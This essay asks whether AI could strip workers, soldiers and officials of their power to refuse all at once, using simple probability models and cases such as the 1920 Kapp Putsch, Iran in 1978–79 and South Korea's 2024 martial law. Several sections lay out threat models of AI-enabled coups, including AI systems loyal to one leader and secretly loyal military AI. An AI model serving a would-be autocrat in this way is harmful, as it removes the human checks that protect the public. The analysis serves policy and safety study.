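# Will workers, soldiers and officials lose their leverage at the same time under AI?

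## What leverage is and why its timing matters

Employers need workers, governments need officials, and rulers need soldiers and police. These people can refuse to cooperate by striking, disobeying orders or delaying paperwork, and the prospect of refusal gives employers and rulers a reason to make concessions. Machines have weakened particular groups before, but general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of work without being rebuilt for each, might weaken workers, soldiers and officials at roughly the same time. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. It is also unclear whether losing power together would leave people less able to resist than losing it one group at a time.

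### What leverage consists of

Leverage is the power a group has because others would lose something if it stopped working or obeying. A group has less leverage when others can easily replace it or when its members find it hard to act together.

The idea has a long history in sociology. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and not to either of them alone. In his notation the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

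P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The befriended child now has an alternative and slowly comes to dominate the other, although neither of the original two has changed.

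For a strike or a refused order, one can turn this into rough arithmetic:

leverage = V × j × (1 − s)

V is the loss if the whole group stopped work and nobody replaced them, j is the share of the group that joins in, and s is the share of the missing work that substitutes cover. Suppose a bus company loses €100,000 on a day when no bus runs. If 80% of drivers strike and agency drivers cover half of the missing journeys, the strike costs the company €40,000 a day. If driverless buses cover 90% of the missing journeys, a strike by the same share of drivers costs it €8,000 a day. The formula is crude because it assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number who stop, whereas a handful of air traffic controllers can close an airport. It also treats j and s as independent, but people who expect their employer to replace them are less likely to walk out.

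US employers may permanently replace workers who strike lawfully over pay and conditions, under a rule that dates from 1938 and that almost no other advanced industrial democracy shares. In *Losing Leverage*, Cynthia Estlund (2023) argues that employers' growing readiness since the 1970s to use or threaten such replacement helped to nearly eliminate private-sector strikes. Employers also point to this option when their staff are deciding whether to unionise. More generally, Estlund argues that an option to replace people weakens them even if nobody uses it. She presents the wider link between replacement options and workers' declining power as a hypothesis, not a tested result, but the mechanism seems hard to deny. Counts of jobs lost to AI could therefore miss much of the loss of leverage, because a credible substitute weakens employees while they still have their jobs.

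Workers also depend on their employers. A worker who could easily find a comparable job is freer to quarrel with an employer than one who could not. If AI makes jobs scarcer as well as making workers easier to replace, workers will depend more on their employers just as their employers come to depend less on them.

Frances Fox Piven, a scholar of protest movements, gives an everyday example of workers' leverage in an interview with Lorraine Minnite (2015), *The Power of Disruption*. If the nannies and maids of a large city stay at home, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may be unable to go to work either. Badly paid workers can thus slow down a financial centre. Soldiers have similar leverage. If the drivers of a supply unit refuse to take fuel to troops guarding a government building, the troops' vehicles will stop even if the troops themselves are loyal. Officials tend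 to use their leverage more quietly. If a minister orders an agency to cancel the benefits of several thousand people, the caseworkers can check every file in full, ask for written legal advice and leave the remaining files in a queue. Most of the benefits could still be in payment months later, without anyone having openly refused the order.

### Leverage, legal rights and the vote

Leverage and rights do not always go together. Dockers in a country that bans strikes still have leverage if ships stay loaded when they stop work, while a pensioner has a vote but no work to withdraw. In *The Power Resources Approach*, Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018) distinguish structural power, which comes from workers' place in production and the labour market, from associational power, which workers gain by organising. They separate both from institutional power, which rests on legal rights and established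 procedures, and which unions can still rely on after their structural and associational power has weakened. Leverage as defined here combines structural and associational power.

This suggests that courts, labour codes and elections might protect people for years after their work is no longer needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, bases part of its answer to fears of human disempowerment on the same expectation, that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

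How long the delay would last depends on why powerful people respect votes and rights. Piven describes the vote as a kind of dependence that a constitution creates, because politicians need votes and nearly everybody has one. But she thinks elections alone do little for people at the bottom. In her account, movements win when their disruption threatens to split a party's coalition and politicians concede something to hold it together. If she is right, a vote loses much of its value once the voter can no longer cause disruption.

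Rights can also affect leverage. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, attributes the loss of typical American workers' leverage in recent decades to institutional changes, such as the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, rather than to technology. The rule on replacing strikers fits that view, since a legal doctrine rather than a machine made the substitute available. Because rights and leverage may support each other, it is difficult to predict how much a fall in one would reduce the other.

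### The argument about AI

The case for concern starts from the claim that states and firms have treated people well partly because they needed them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a political version of this argument in 2021, using a theory of democratisation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In that theory, industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy, because a factory is harder to seize and divide than an estate, and its owner benefits from schools that voters want. Elites also had more to fear from refusing democracy, because crowds form more easily in cities and mass armies arm commoners. Garfinkel applied this reasoning to AI. If machines do the work and suppress protests, elites lose both reasons to accept democracy, and neither strikes nor resistance to conscription put pressure on anyone. He was tentative, noting that the theory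 leaves many historical cases unexplained.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues broadened the claim in their January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they could not run without human participation. They also argued that competition could remove that participation as machines became cheaper than people in one role after another, even if no AI system sought power. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He conceded that he could not decisively explain why people who still legally owned a vast machine economy would fail to keep even a small share of its output, though he thought their position would be very vulnerable.

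*The Intelligence Curse*, an April 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives a more explicit account of the incentives. It argues that powerful actors (states, companies and large bureaucracies) look after people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the actors' hold on power through votes or revolt. An actor that earns its income from AI loses the first reason. Drago and Laine use this to answer the common claim that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well still want human teachers, but a state that expects no taxable work from the pupils has little reason to fund the school. They expect cultures and institutions to change slowly, but think incentives usually win out in the long run.

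The threat of revolt remains, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) describes how AI could weaken it. The paper points out that even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Because any of these people can refuse, a leader has to win and keep supporters. AI systems that could do all three kinds of work, and that obeyed one person, would remove that need. A leader could seize power without persuading an army, keep services running through a general strike, and afterwards discard even the allies who had helped.

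That conclusion depends on demanding conditions. The AI systems must surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and control robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. They must also be loyal to the leader, which Davidson and his co-authors do not take for granted. They expect pressure to make military and government systems follow the law, and they recommend that these systems do so. An AI system that refused an illegal order would restore some of the restraint that a reluctant soldier provides. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay that makes a similar argument, adds that autonomous forces still require maintenance, infrastructure and supply chains. People have leverage over the machines' owner as long as they do that work.

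If all this is right, AI would be unusual in shifting leverage in many domains at once. Earlier technologies shifted it in one domain and left the others much as they were. Drago and Laine borrow an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and power became more centralised. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and mass infantry displaced the charioteers. Both metals changed who could fight, but rulers still needed people to grow food.

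### The comparison with oil states

The main evidence in The Intelligence Curse comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from a natural resource instead of taxing what their citizens produce. A government with oil earns revenue whether or not its population can read, so it has little financial reason to educate anyone beyond the people who get the oil to port. Drago and Laine propose watching for the same pattern with AI by tracking where government revenue comes from. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, and resource income provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to supply a similar share of a rich country's revenue, its government would be similarly tempted to invest less in its citizens.

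Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker than some others. The country has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground produce no income, and the World Bank passage that Drago and Laine quote attributes the poverty to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule.

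The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and in each a single autocrat held power for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Eibl and Hertog's figure for Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, counts Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.) Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers buy off the population with welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt, and otherwise keep the money. Norway did better still, but it already had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy when it found oil.

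So how people fared did not depend only on whether their rulers needed them economically. A deeper problem with the comparison is that oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but not on soldiers, police, clerks or engineers. The Sultan of Oman presumably had reason to fear an uprising in part because suppressing one takes many people, some of whom might refuse. Drago and Laine see this difference and conclude that AI would be worse than oil, since it could also take over managing, administering and fighting, while surveillance exposed plots early and cheap drones defeated rebels. They may be right, but oil states cannot be the evidence for it, because their populations lost leverage in one domain and kept it in the others.

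### Synchronous and staggered loss

Synchronous loss occurs when workers, soldiers and officials all lose their leverage within a period too short for one group to help another. In a staggered loss, one group loses its leverage well before the next, so some can still exert pressure by withholding their cooperation when others cannot. No fixed number of years separates the two cases. Four years might be plenty of time for soldiers to help dismissed dockers they already sympathise with, but much too short for unions and civil servants who have never cooperated and would have to build an organisation first.

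Forethought gives one reason why workers, soldiers and officials might lose their leverage together: once AI can automate AI research, the abilities needed for weapons development, administration and ordinary work could appear at around the same time. Drago and Laine expect a less even process, in which people may still earn money from manual labour after software has taken over desk work, until robots improve. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* puts a much smaller group first to lose leverage, the researchers at leading AI companies, who can command enormous pay while they work to automate their own jobs. The timing also depends on adoption, because people keep their leverage until the organisations they work for come to rely on AI. A retailer, a tax office and an army could all buy the same system in the same month and come to rely on it many years apart.

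It is also unclear whether losing leverage together would make resistance stronger or weaker, because plausible mechanisms point in opposite directions. When groups lose leverage at different times, an employer or government can divide and rule, imposing losses on one group while the others, not yet affected, stay out of it. A simultaneous loss would give everyone a grievance at once. Duvenaud thinks it would also give them time, since people without jobs can protest all day, though he expects governments to respond with repression because they would no longer need those people to get to work. But a staggered loss leaves allies who can still do damage by refusing to cooperate, and joint refusals have mattered in political crises. Emerson observed that weaker parties gain power by forming a coalition, but that power depends on what the members can withhold, which may be very little if the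 losses have already reached all three domains.

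## How refusals by workers, soldiers and officials reinforce one another

A coalition's advantage over its separate members depends on how their refusals combine. One group may back up another, as when officials block an order that soldiers would have obeyed. Or a ruler may survive any single refusal but fall when two groups refuse together. In both cases, the effect of losing all three kinds of leverage differs from the sum of the effects of losing each one alone.

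### Why the losses do not add up

Suppose a leader tries to abuse power, for example by cancelling an election. For illustration, assume that workers, soldiers and officials each have a 0.3 probability of refusing effectively, independently of one another. Once machines have taken over a group's work, the group can still protest, but its refusal has no effect, so its probability falls to zero.

Suppose each group has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If one refusal is enough to stop an abuse, the abuse succeeds only when every group complies. With three groups, the chance of that is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance of stopping the abuse is 66%. The chance of stopping it falls to 51% with two groups and 30% with one. If it takes two refusals, the chance of stopping the abuse is 22% with three groups (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), 9% with two, because both must refuse, and zero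 with one.

Studying each group separately, on the assumption that the other two keep their leverage, can understate or overstate the total loss. If one refusal is enough, losing any one group reduces protection by about 15 percentage points (from 66% to 51%). The three separate losses add up to 44 points, but losing all three groups removes all 66, because each estimate includes backups that would also disappear. If two refusals are needed, each separate loss is about 13 points. These add up to 38, although there were only 22 points to lose, because losing the first group removes more than half of the protection and a group left on its own can achieve nothing.

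The groups would probably not decide independently. Soldiers have relatives who work in factories and offices, and a flagrant abuse might outrage all of them. In the extreme case, either all the groups refuse, with probability 0.3, or none does.

| Groups able to refuse | One refusal enough, independent | One refusal enough, all or none | Two refusals needed, independent | Two refusals needed, all or none |
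|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 66% | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| Two | 51% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| One | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Correlation therefore lowers the chance of stopping an abuse when one refusal is enough, because when one group complies, the others do too. It raises the chance when two refusals are needed. Less extreme correlation has smaller effects. If half of all abuses are flagrant, and each group refuses flagrant abuses with probability 0.5 and subtler ones with probability 0.1, three groups stop 57% of abuses when one refusal is enough and 26% when two are needed.

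The effect of automating one group's work also depends on why refusals are correlated. If all the groups are reacting to the same outrage, the others remain as likely to refuse as before. But if one group's refusal encourages another's, automating the first group's work also makes the second less likely to refuse. Suppose workers strike with probability 0.3, and soldiers refuse with probability 0.6 during an effective strike and 0.3 otherwise. Soldiers then refuse 39% of the time overall. If machines replace the workers but not the soldiers, soldiers refuse only 30% of the time.

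There is some reason to expect refusals by workers and officials to influence soldiers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the rest to do. So plotters capture radio stations to announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers disliked the coup, as long as they did not know how many others felt the same. A general strike, or a ministry that openly rejects the plotters' orders, would presumably make the announcement harder to believe.

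### Germany, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch began when soldiers refused to obey an elected government. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and the government ordered a naval brigade led by Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, would not accept the order. On the night of 12–13 March the brigade marched on the capital and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The defence minister wanted the army to resist, but nearly all his senior officers were unwilling to fire on fellow soldiers. The president and most ministers fled.

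An appeal issued in the names of the Social Democratic ministers called for a general strike, and the trade unions backed it. As many as 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Meanwhile, senior officials in the ministries refused to carry out Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not release money on his authority. Kapp held the government buildings and had several thousand armed men, but he could not govern or pay for much. He gave up on 17 March, and the brigade left Berlin the next day.

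The strikers and the officials acted at almost the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The officials' refusal probably had an effect sooner, since a central bank can withhold money on the first morning, while a city takes longer to run short of supplies. The strike then made it harder for Kapp to work around uncooperative officials. The army's passivity helped him take office, but it also meant that most of the army did not try to break the strike for him.

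Davidson says on the AXRP podcast that a future coup might need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to its leader, if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. In Germany's 1920 Kapp Putsch, similarly, a small force revolted while most of the army stood aside, but the coup failed because the plotters depended on civilians. If Kapp had controlled automated ministries and power stations, the army's inaction might have been enough for him to succeed.

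The strikers' leverage had limits. In the industrial Ruhr, some of them turned the strike into an armed uprising with at least 50,000 fighters. The restored government sent in the army and paramilitary units, including some that had sided with the putsch, and these troops obeyed. More than 1,000 rebels died. The workers had helped bring down a government that lacked the support of its officials, but they could not hold territory against soldiers who were willing to shoot.

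### Iran, 1978–79

In Iran, workers and officials refused to cooperate well before most soldiers did. Protests against the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had been growing since January 1978. On 8 September troops fired on a crowd in Tehran, killing dozens, and the next day workers at the city's oil refinery went on strike. By late October the strikes had reached the southern oilfields. Oil production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million.

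Civil servants joined the strikes during the autumn. Customs officers left goods at the border, and central bank employees circulated a list of prominent people who had supposedly moved fortunes abroad. The strikes deprived the government of revenue and administration at the same time, and the list gave the public another reason to be angry.

The Shah appointed a military government in November. Troops forced many oil workers back to work and production partly recovered, but the workers walked out again in December and exports stopped by the end of the month. Soldiers could occupy an oilfield and arrest the strike's leaders, but they could not easily do the technicians' work. By then, growing numbers of conscripts were deserting. The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979. In February air force technicians mutinied at a base in Tehran, and on 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves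 neutral, which ended the monarchy.

The order of events fits the idea that the strikes encouraged soldiers to refuse. Months of lost oil income, and a military government that could not restore it, gave soldiers good reason to think the Shah would lose. But the order does not prove it, because soldiers also faced enormous crowds and appeals from religious leaders, and some might have deserted without any strike.

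Even in an oil state, then, a few tens of thousands of workers could cut off the income that paid the soldiers and officials. If the oilfields had run themselves, the Shah could have gone on paying both. (The revolution replaced him with an Islamic republic that was itself authoritarian, so a successful refusal does not guarantee a better government.)

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demanded that, so the outcome depended on whether enough lawmakers could get into the building and vote. Yoon ordered two generals, Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command and Kwak Jong-geun of the Special Warfare Command, to take control of the building.

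The first useful refusals came from officers. Staff at the Capital Defense Command delayed the special forces' arrival by holding up permission for their helicopters to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Lawmakers climbed fences, while parliamentary staff built barricades and a crowd gathered outside. Kwak later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had got in voted to end martial law. The vote gave the commanders a legal reason to withdraw, and Yoon lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m.

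Among officials, the deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, testified that he had declined to help arrest politicians. Organised labour had little chance to affect the outcome, because the largest militant union federation announced its strike on the morning of 4 December, after the vote. The crisis lasted six hours, compared with five days for the Kapp Putsch and five months between Tehran's refinery strike and the army's declaration of neutrality. Simple probabilities leave out this difference in speed. Workers may be an excellent backup when a government needs revenue the following month, but they may be no help when it is trying to block a vote the same night.

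Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* uses the South Korean officers as its main example of a check that automation could remove, and says their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That seems right, although "refused" overstates what some of them did. Lee and Kwak sent troops to the parliament. Delay and a reluctance to use force once there helped most, because lawmakers and citizens used the time. An automated unit that arrived promptly and cleared the chamber might have prevented the vote without firing a shot.

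Yoon's bodyguards show that obedience can change within days. On 3 January 2025, after the Assembly had impeached Yoon and suspended his powers, about 200 security personnel stopped investigators from arresting him at his residence. When the investigators returned on 15 January, most of the guards stayed out of the way. Singh's account would predict something like this, since the guards had even less reason than before to expect Yoon to win, but they may also have feared prosecution.

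### Evidence on soldiers' defections

All three crises are famous partly because the refusals worked, so we need a sample that includes failures to judge how often refusals work. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compiled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only if security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, which excluded cases where only a few soldiers deserted or where only civil servants were disloyal.

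Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the odds of success, relative to failure, by 46.5. Stephan and Chenoweth describe nonviolent campaigns with defections as forty-six times more likely to succeed, which is misleading because odds are not probabilities. Leaving aside partial successes, a campaign with a 50% chance of success would move to about 98%. That is still an enormous effect, but an estimate this large, from 94 campaigns and a model with nine variables, is probably very imprecise. Among 173 violent campaigns, the ratio was 2.1 and not statistically significant. Among all campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, whether violent or nonviolent, it was 4.4.

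Only about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns involved large-scale defections from the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in some of the others, civilians or bureaucrats changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Their data are not enough to test this, but we would expect it if one group's defection can make up for the absence of another's.

The largest doubt is whether defections cause campaigns to succeed. The dataset has one observation for each campaign, from its peak year, so it does not show whether soldiers defected before the government was losing or because it was losing. If soldiers try to join the winning side, as Singh argues, defections and success would be correlated even if defections had no effect. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality. The three crises provide a little evidence about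 timing. In South Korea the officers' delays clearly came before the vote, whereas the Iranian army declared itself neutral when the monarchy had nearly collapsed.

A single measure of defection also hides differences between kinds of disloyalty. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated these kinds and found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support more likely. Desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns. The delays in Seoul look like shirking. That may be the easiest kind of disloyalty to remove through automation, because a machine can carry out an order at full speed unless somebody has designed it to question the order.

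### Missing failures

Failed campaigns are easier to overlook than successful ones, especially if they were peaceful. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the article. Dworschak cites a count by Fabrice Lehoucq of 13 South American campaigns missing from the book's dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones.

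Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance*, go further, arguing that the book misreported some results and that others do not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. They also describe the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in the title of a working paper, which Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page dates to August.

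This dispute is mainly about violence and nonviolence, and it has less bearing on defections. Governments probably used obedient soldiers to crush many of the missing campaigns early. Adding failures without defections to the data would strengthen the statistical link between defections and success. It would also lower the overall success rate, so 0.3 could be too high an estimate of how often a group refuses effectively.

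### Evidence on organised labour

For *Striking it Free* (2017), Butcher, Gray and Mitchell collected data on whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance campaigns. Union participation made short-term success more likely and failure less likely, and it improved the prospects for democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size was not reliably associated with avoiding failure or with later democratisation.

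*Striking it Free* identifies two advantages of unions. Their involvement brings leverage because they belong to networks on which the state partly depends, and they are harder to destroy because they have local branches within a national structure. If AI made its members' work replaceable, a union could lose that leverage but keep its branches and meeting halls for years. It might go on organising protests that the government could safely ignore.

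Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, looked at who dominated each major protest movement from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was more likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers than any other movements, and clearly more likely than when there was no mass protest. The evidence that urban middle-class movements led to democracy was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform. The link between workers' movements and democracy was stronger in more urban societies.

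These results fit the view that leverage matters, but other explanations are possible. Industrial workers may form strong movements mainly in countries that are already becoming richer and more urban, and unions may join campaigns that look likely to win. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig tried to account for alternative explanations, and the result for industrial workers held up well, though statistical controls cannot fully rule out such selection. They also attribute the workers' record to both a strong preference for democracy and the capacity to force change. Only the capacity depends on anyone needing their work, so if the preference explains most of their record, automation would reduce their movements' chances of success by less than the historical pattern implies.

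The historical pattern may be too optimistic a guide to the present. According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010. The decline in these movements' success rate began long before AI could replace many workers, soldiers or officials, so further automation would weaken movements that were already losing most of the time.

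## Why earlier technologies took leverage from one group at a time

Earlier technologies weakened particular groups, but they did not end employers' and rulers' need for all groups at once. After more than a century of machines replacing people, German strikers could still cut off Berlin's electricity in 1920, and Iranian workers could still stop oil exports in 1978. One reason is that each machine did a narrow range of tasks, so other groups remained as necessary as before. Another is that employers and governments needed people for new jobs as old ones disappeared, and some of the new jobs gave workers more leverage than the old ones had.

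Earlier machines could each do only a narrow range of work. From the 1860s American farmers began to thresh grain with steam engines, which were more than a hundred times as productive as hand tools and horses, but a threshing machine could not do the work of coal miners, palace guards or tax officials. New jobs protected workers' leverage less dependably than this narrowness did, because they took decades to appear and often gave leverage to different people from those who had lost it.

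### From farms to factories

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census and survey data to follow American occupations back to 1880, when more than 40% of workers were farmers or farm labourers. That share fell by about four percentage points a decade, to about 3% in 1970. Blue-collar jobs (construction, manufacturing, transport and repair, among others) made up about 40% of employment in 1880 and still did in 1960. Because the workforce had grown, this steady share meant many millions of extra jobs. Blue-collar work began to decline only after that, falling to 20% of employment by 2010. Professional and managerial jobs grew from under 10% of employment in 1880 to about 45% in 2024, and since 1970 their growth has fully offset the blue-collar losses.

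Farm work had nearly finished shrinking when factory work started to shrink, partly because new technology spread slowly. Farmers finished mechanising only when tractors with internal combustion engines spread in the 1910s and 1920s, and only half of American factory capacity had electric power by the early 1920s, four decades after Edison's light bulb. A farm labourer's children had time to move to a city and find a factory job, even if the labourer never did.

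Employment shares are a poor guide to leverage, though. Farm labourers worked in small groups across a wide area and could rarely stop anything larger than one harvest. A few hundred workers could stop a whole company if they worked in a factory the rest of it depended on. Many families probably gained a lot of leverage by moving from farm to factory, even where the work was unpleasant.

### Coal miners and the switch to oil

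Coal gave some workers leverage that none had held before. Until about 1800 people got nearly all their energy from crops, animals, wood, wind and water, and these came from so many places that nobody could cut off the supply. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that this changed with coal because a country's energy then moved along a few routes, from the pit to the railway and on to ports, factories and power stations. Miners, railway workers and dockers could block those routes.

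Miners were also unusually ready to strike. They worked in pairs in underground chambers with little supervision, and they fought to keep that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries. Strikes in German coalfields in 1889 shocked the new Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into abandoning Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. Mitchell thinks the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

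Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, pumps push it through pipelines, and tankers carry it across oceans. If a strike closed one oilfield, tankers could load at another. Coal mostly stayed in its own region. Countries exported only about 15% of it during the twentieth century, compared with 60–80% of oil from the 1920s onwards. After the Second World War, American planners used scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to bring Middle Eastern oil to Europe more quickly. According to Mitchell, they justified this partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners.

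Oil was also cheap and suited cars, ships and aircraft better than coal did, so that motive may not explain the whole switch. Miners lost their leverage slowly. When oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, British miners' position improved because the substitute for coal had suddenly become expensive. Their overtime ban that winter led the government to restrict much of industry to a three-day week, and the prime minister called an election and lost office.

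Oil gave leverage to other workers, too. In 1948 strikers shut down K3, a pumping station in Iraq that supplied fuel to the other stations on its pipelines. After two weeks the company stopped food from reaching them and surrounded the station with armed guards and armoured vehicles, and the strikers left. In Saudi Arabia, the authorities answered a ten-day oil strike in 1953 with martial law and promises of reform. Europe had come to rely partly on workers whose employers and governments were willing to use force against them, and whose new leverage did nothing for miners in Wales.

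### How labour conflict followed the factories

The sociologist Beverly Silver found a similar pattern in manufacturing. Her chapter *Labor Movements and Capital Mobility*, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), uses newspaper reports to follow labour unrest in the car industry from 1930 onwards. Strong labour movements emerged almost everywhere that car makers rapidly expanded mass production. Each time, companies moved production to places with cheaper and supposedly more obedient workers. This weakened the old workforce but strengthened the new one.

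The assembly line made individual workers easy to replace, because their tasks took little skill, but it also let a few of them stop everyone else's work. In *Labour unrest and the successive geographical restructuring of the world automobile industry*, Silver (2010) describes how workers at General Motors occupied key plants in Flint, Michigan, from 30 December 1936. The company's output fell from 50,000 cars a month to just 125 in the first week of February, and by 12 March it had signed a contract with the union. That same year it acquired an engine plant in Buffalo to depend less on Flint.

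Western Europe's car output then grew from 1.1 million in 1950 to 10.4 million in 1970. In the autumn of 1969 Fiat's workers in Turin severely disrupted production with short, coordinated stoppages, and for some years they had a real say in how the factory ran. Fiat responded with robots and a restructuring that cut its workforce from 140,000 to 90,000. Meanwhile car makers were investing heavily in Brazil, where a military dictatorship had crushed the old unions. In São Bernardo, an industrial suburb of São Paulo, manufacturing employment rose from about 4,000 in 1950 to 75,000 in 1970. A wave of strikes there in 1978 won large pay rises and recognition for independent unions. Car workers in South Korea and South Africa built strong labour movements in the following decade.

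*Labor Movements and Product Cycles* (Silver 2003), another chapter of the same book, argues that the main sites of protest moved from industry to industry as new sectors rose, as well as from country to country. It finds the same cycle in textiles, the leading industry of the nineteenth century. These shifts took time, and *Workers of the World*, Moody's review of the book, notes that strikes tend to increase when an industry reaches its mature phase. If AI creates new kinds of work, the people doing it could therefore spend years without much collective leverage, even if employers depend on them from the start.

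The cycle also depended on each new factory needing a large workforce. Moving production from Detroit to São Bernardo gave Brazilian workers leverage only because car makers had to hire tens of thousands of them. A company that opened a fully automated plant would weaken its old workers without giving leverage to a new group. Fiat's robots were a step toward this, although the company still needed 90,000 people.

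### The rise and decline of mass armies

Railways made ordinary men more necessary as soldiers in the same decades that machinery made them less necessary on farms. Before railways, an army took much of its food from the land it crossed, so an army of several million would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compared the wartime forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They set the first turning point at 1859, when France became the first country to make significant military use of railways. After that date, wartime forces were on average about 2 million larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged only 1.6% in the eighteenth century.

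They set the second turning point at 1970, roughly when accurate cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs arrived. A commander who can destroy a bridge from hundreds of kilometres away needs fewer soldiers near it. After 1970, wartime forces were about 1.2 million smaller, other things equal, and the share of people mobilised returned to about its pre-1859 level.

The evidence on railways is much better than that on missiles. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and this link generally held when Onorato and colleagues left out both world wars. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which could not travel by rail. Between 1813 and 1917 the army grew by 1,231% and the navy by a little over 150%. But the link between cruise missiles and smaller forces disappears when the world wars are left out. Great powers also fought few wars after 1970,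 so forces may have shrunk mainly because no war required large ones.

Rulers who needed mass armies had reason to make concessions to the people who would serve in them. Alesina, Reich and Riboni make this argument in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). In their account, elites who wanted the population to fight began to provide public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity. As the promotion of national identity shows, a ruler who depends on people can also persuade them to want what the ruler wants.

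Industrial war made workers more necessary at the same time as soldiers, because armies needed shells, coal and trains. *Labor, War and World Politics* (Silver, 2004) gives the example of Belgium, where workers held mass strikes with universal suffrage as a central demand in six of the years between 1886 and 1913. When the First World War began, Belgium still gave older men with property three votes. By the end of the war it had equal suffrage for men. Workers and soldiers gained much of their leverage together, though groups may usually have lost it one at a time.

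### The growth of the state

Governments were taking on more work for most of this period, and they needed officials to do it. Public spending in the United Kingdom rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 32.2% in 1960 and 43.0% in 1980, according to figures by the economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht reproduced in Econlib's *Government Growth*. In Sweden it rose from 10.4% to 31.0% and then 60.1% over the same years. Tanzi and Schuknecht (1996) describe 1960 to 1980 as a time of unprecedented enthusiasm for government spending.

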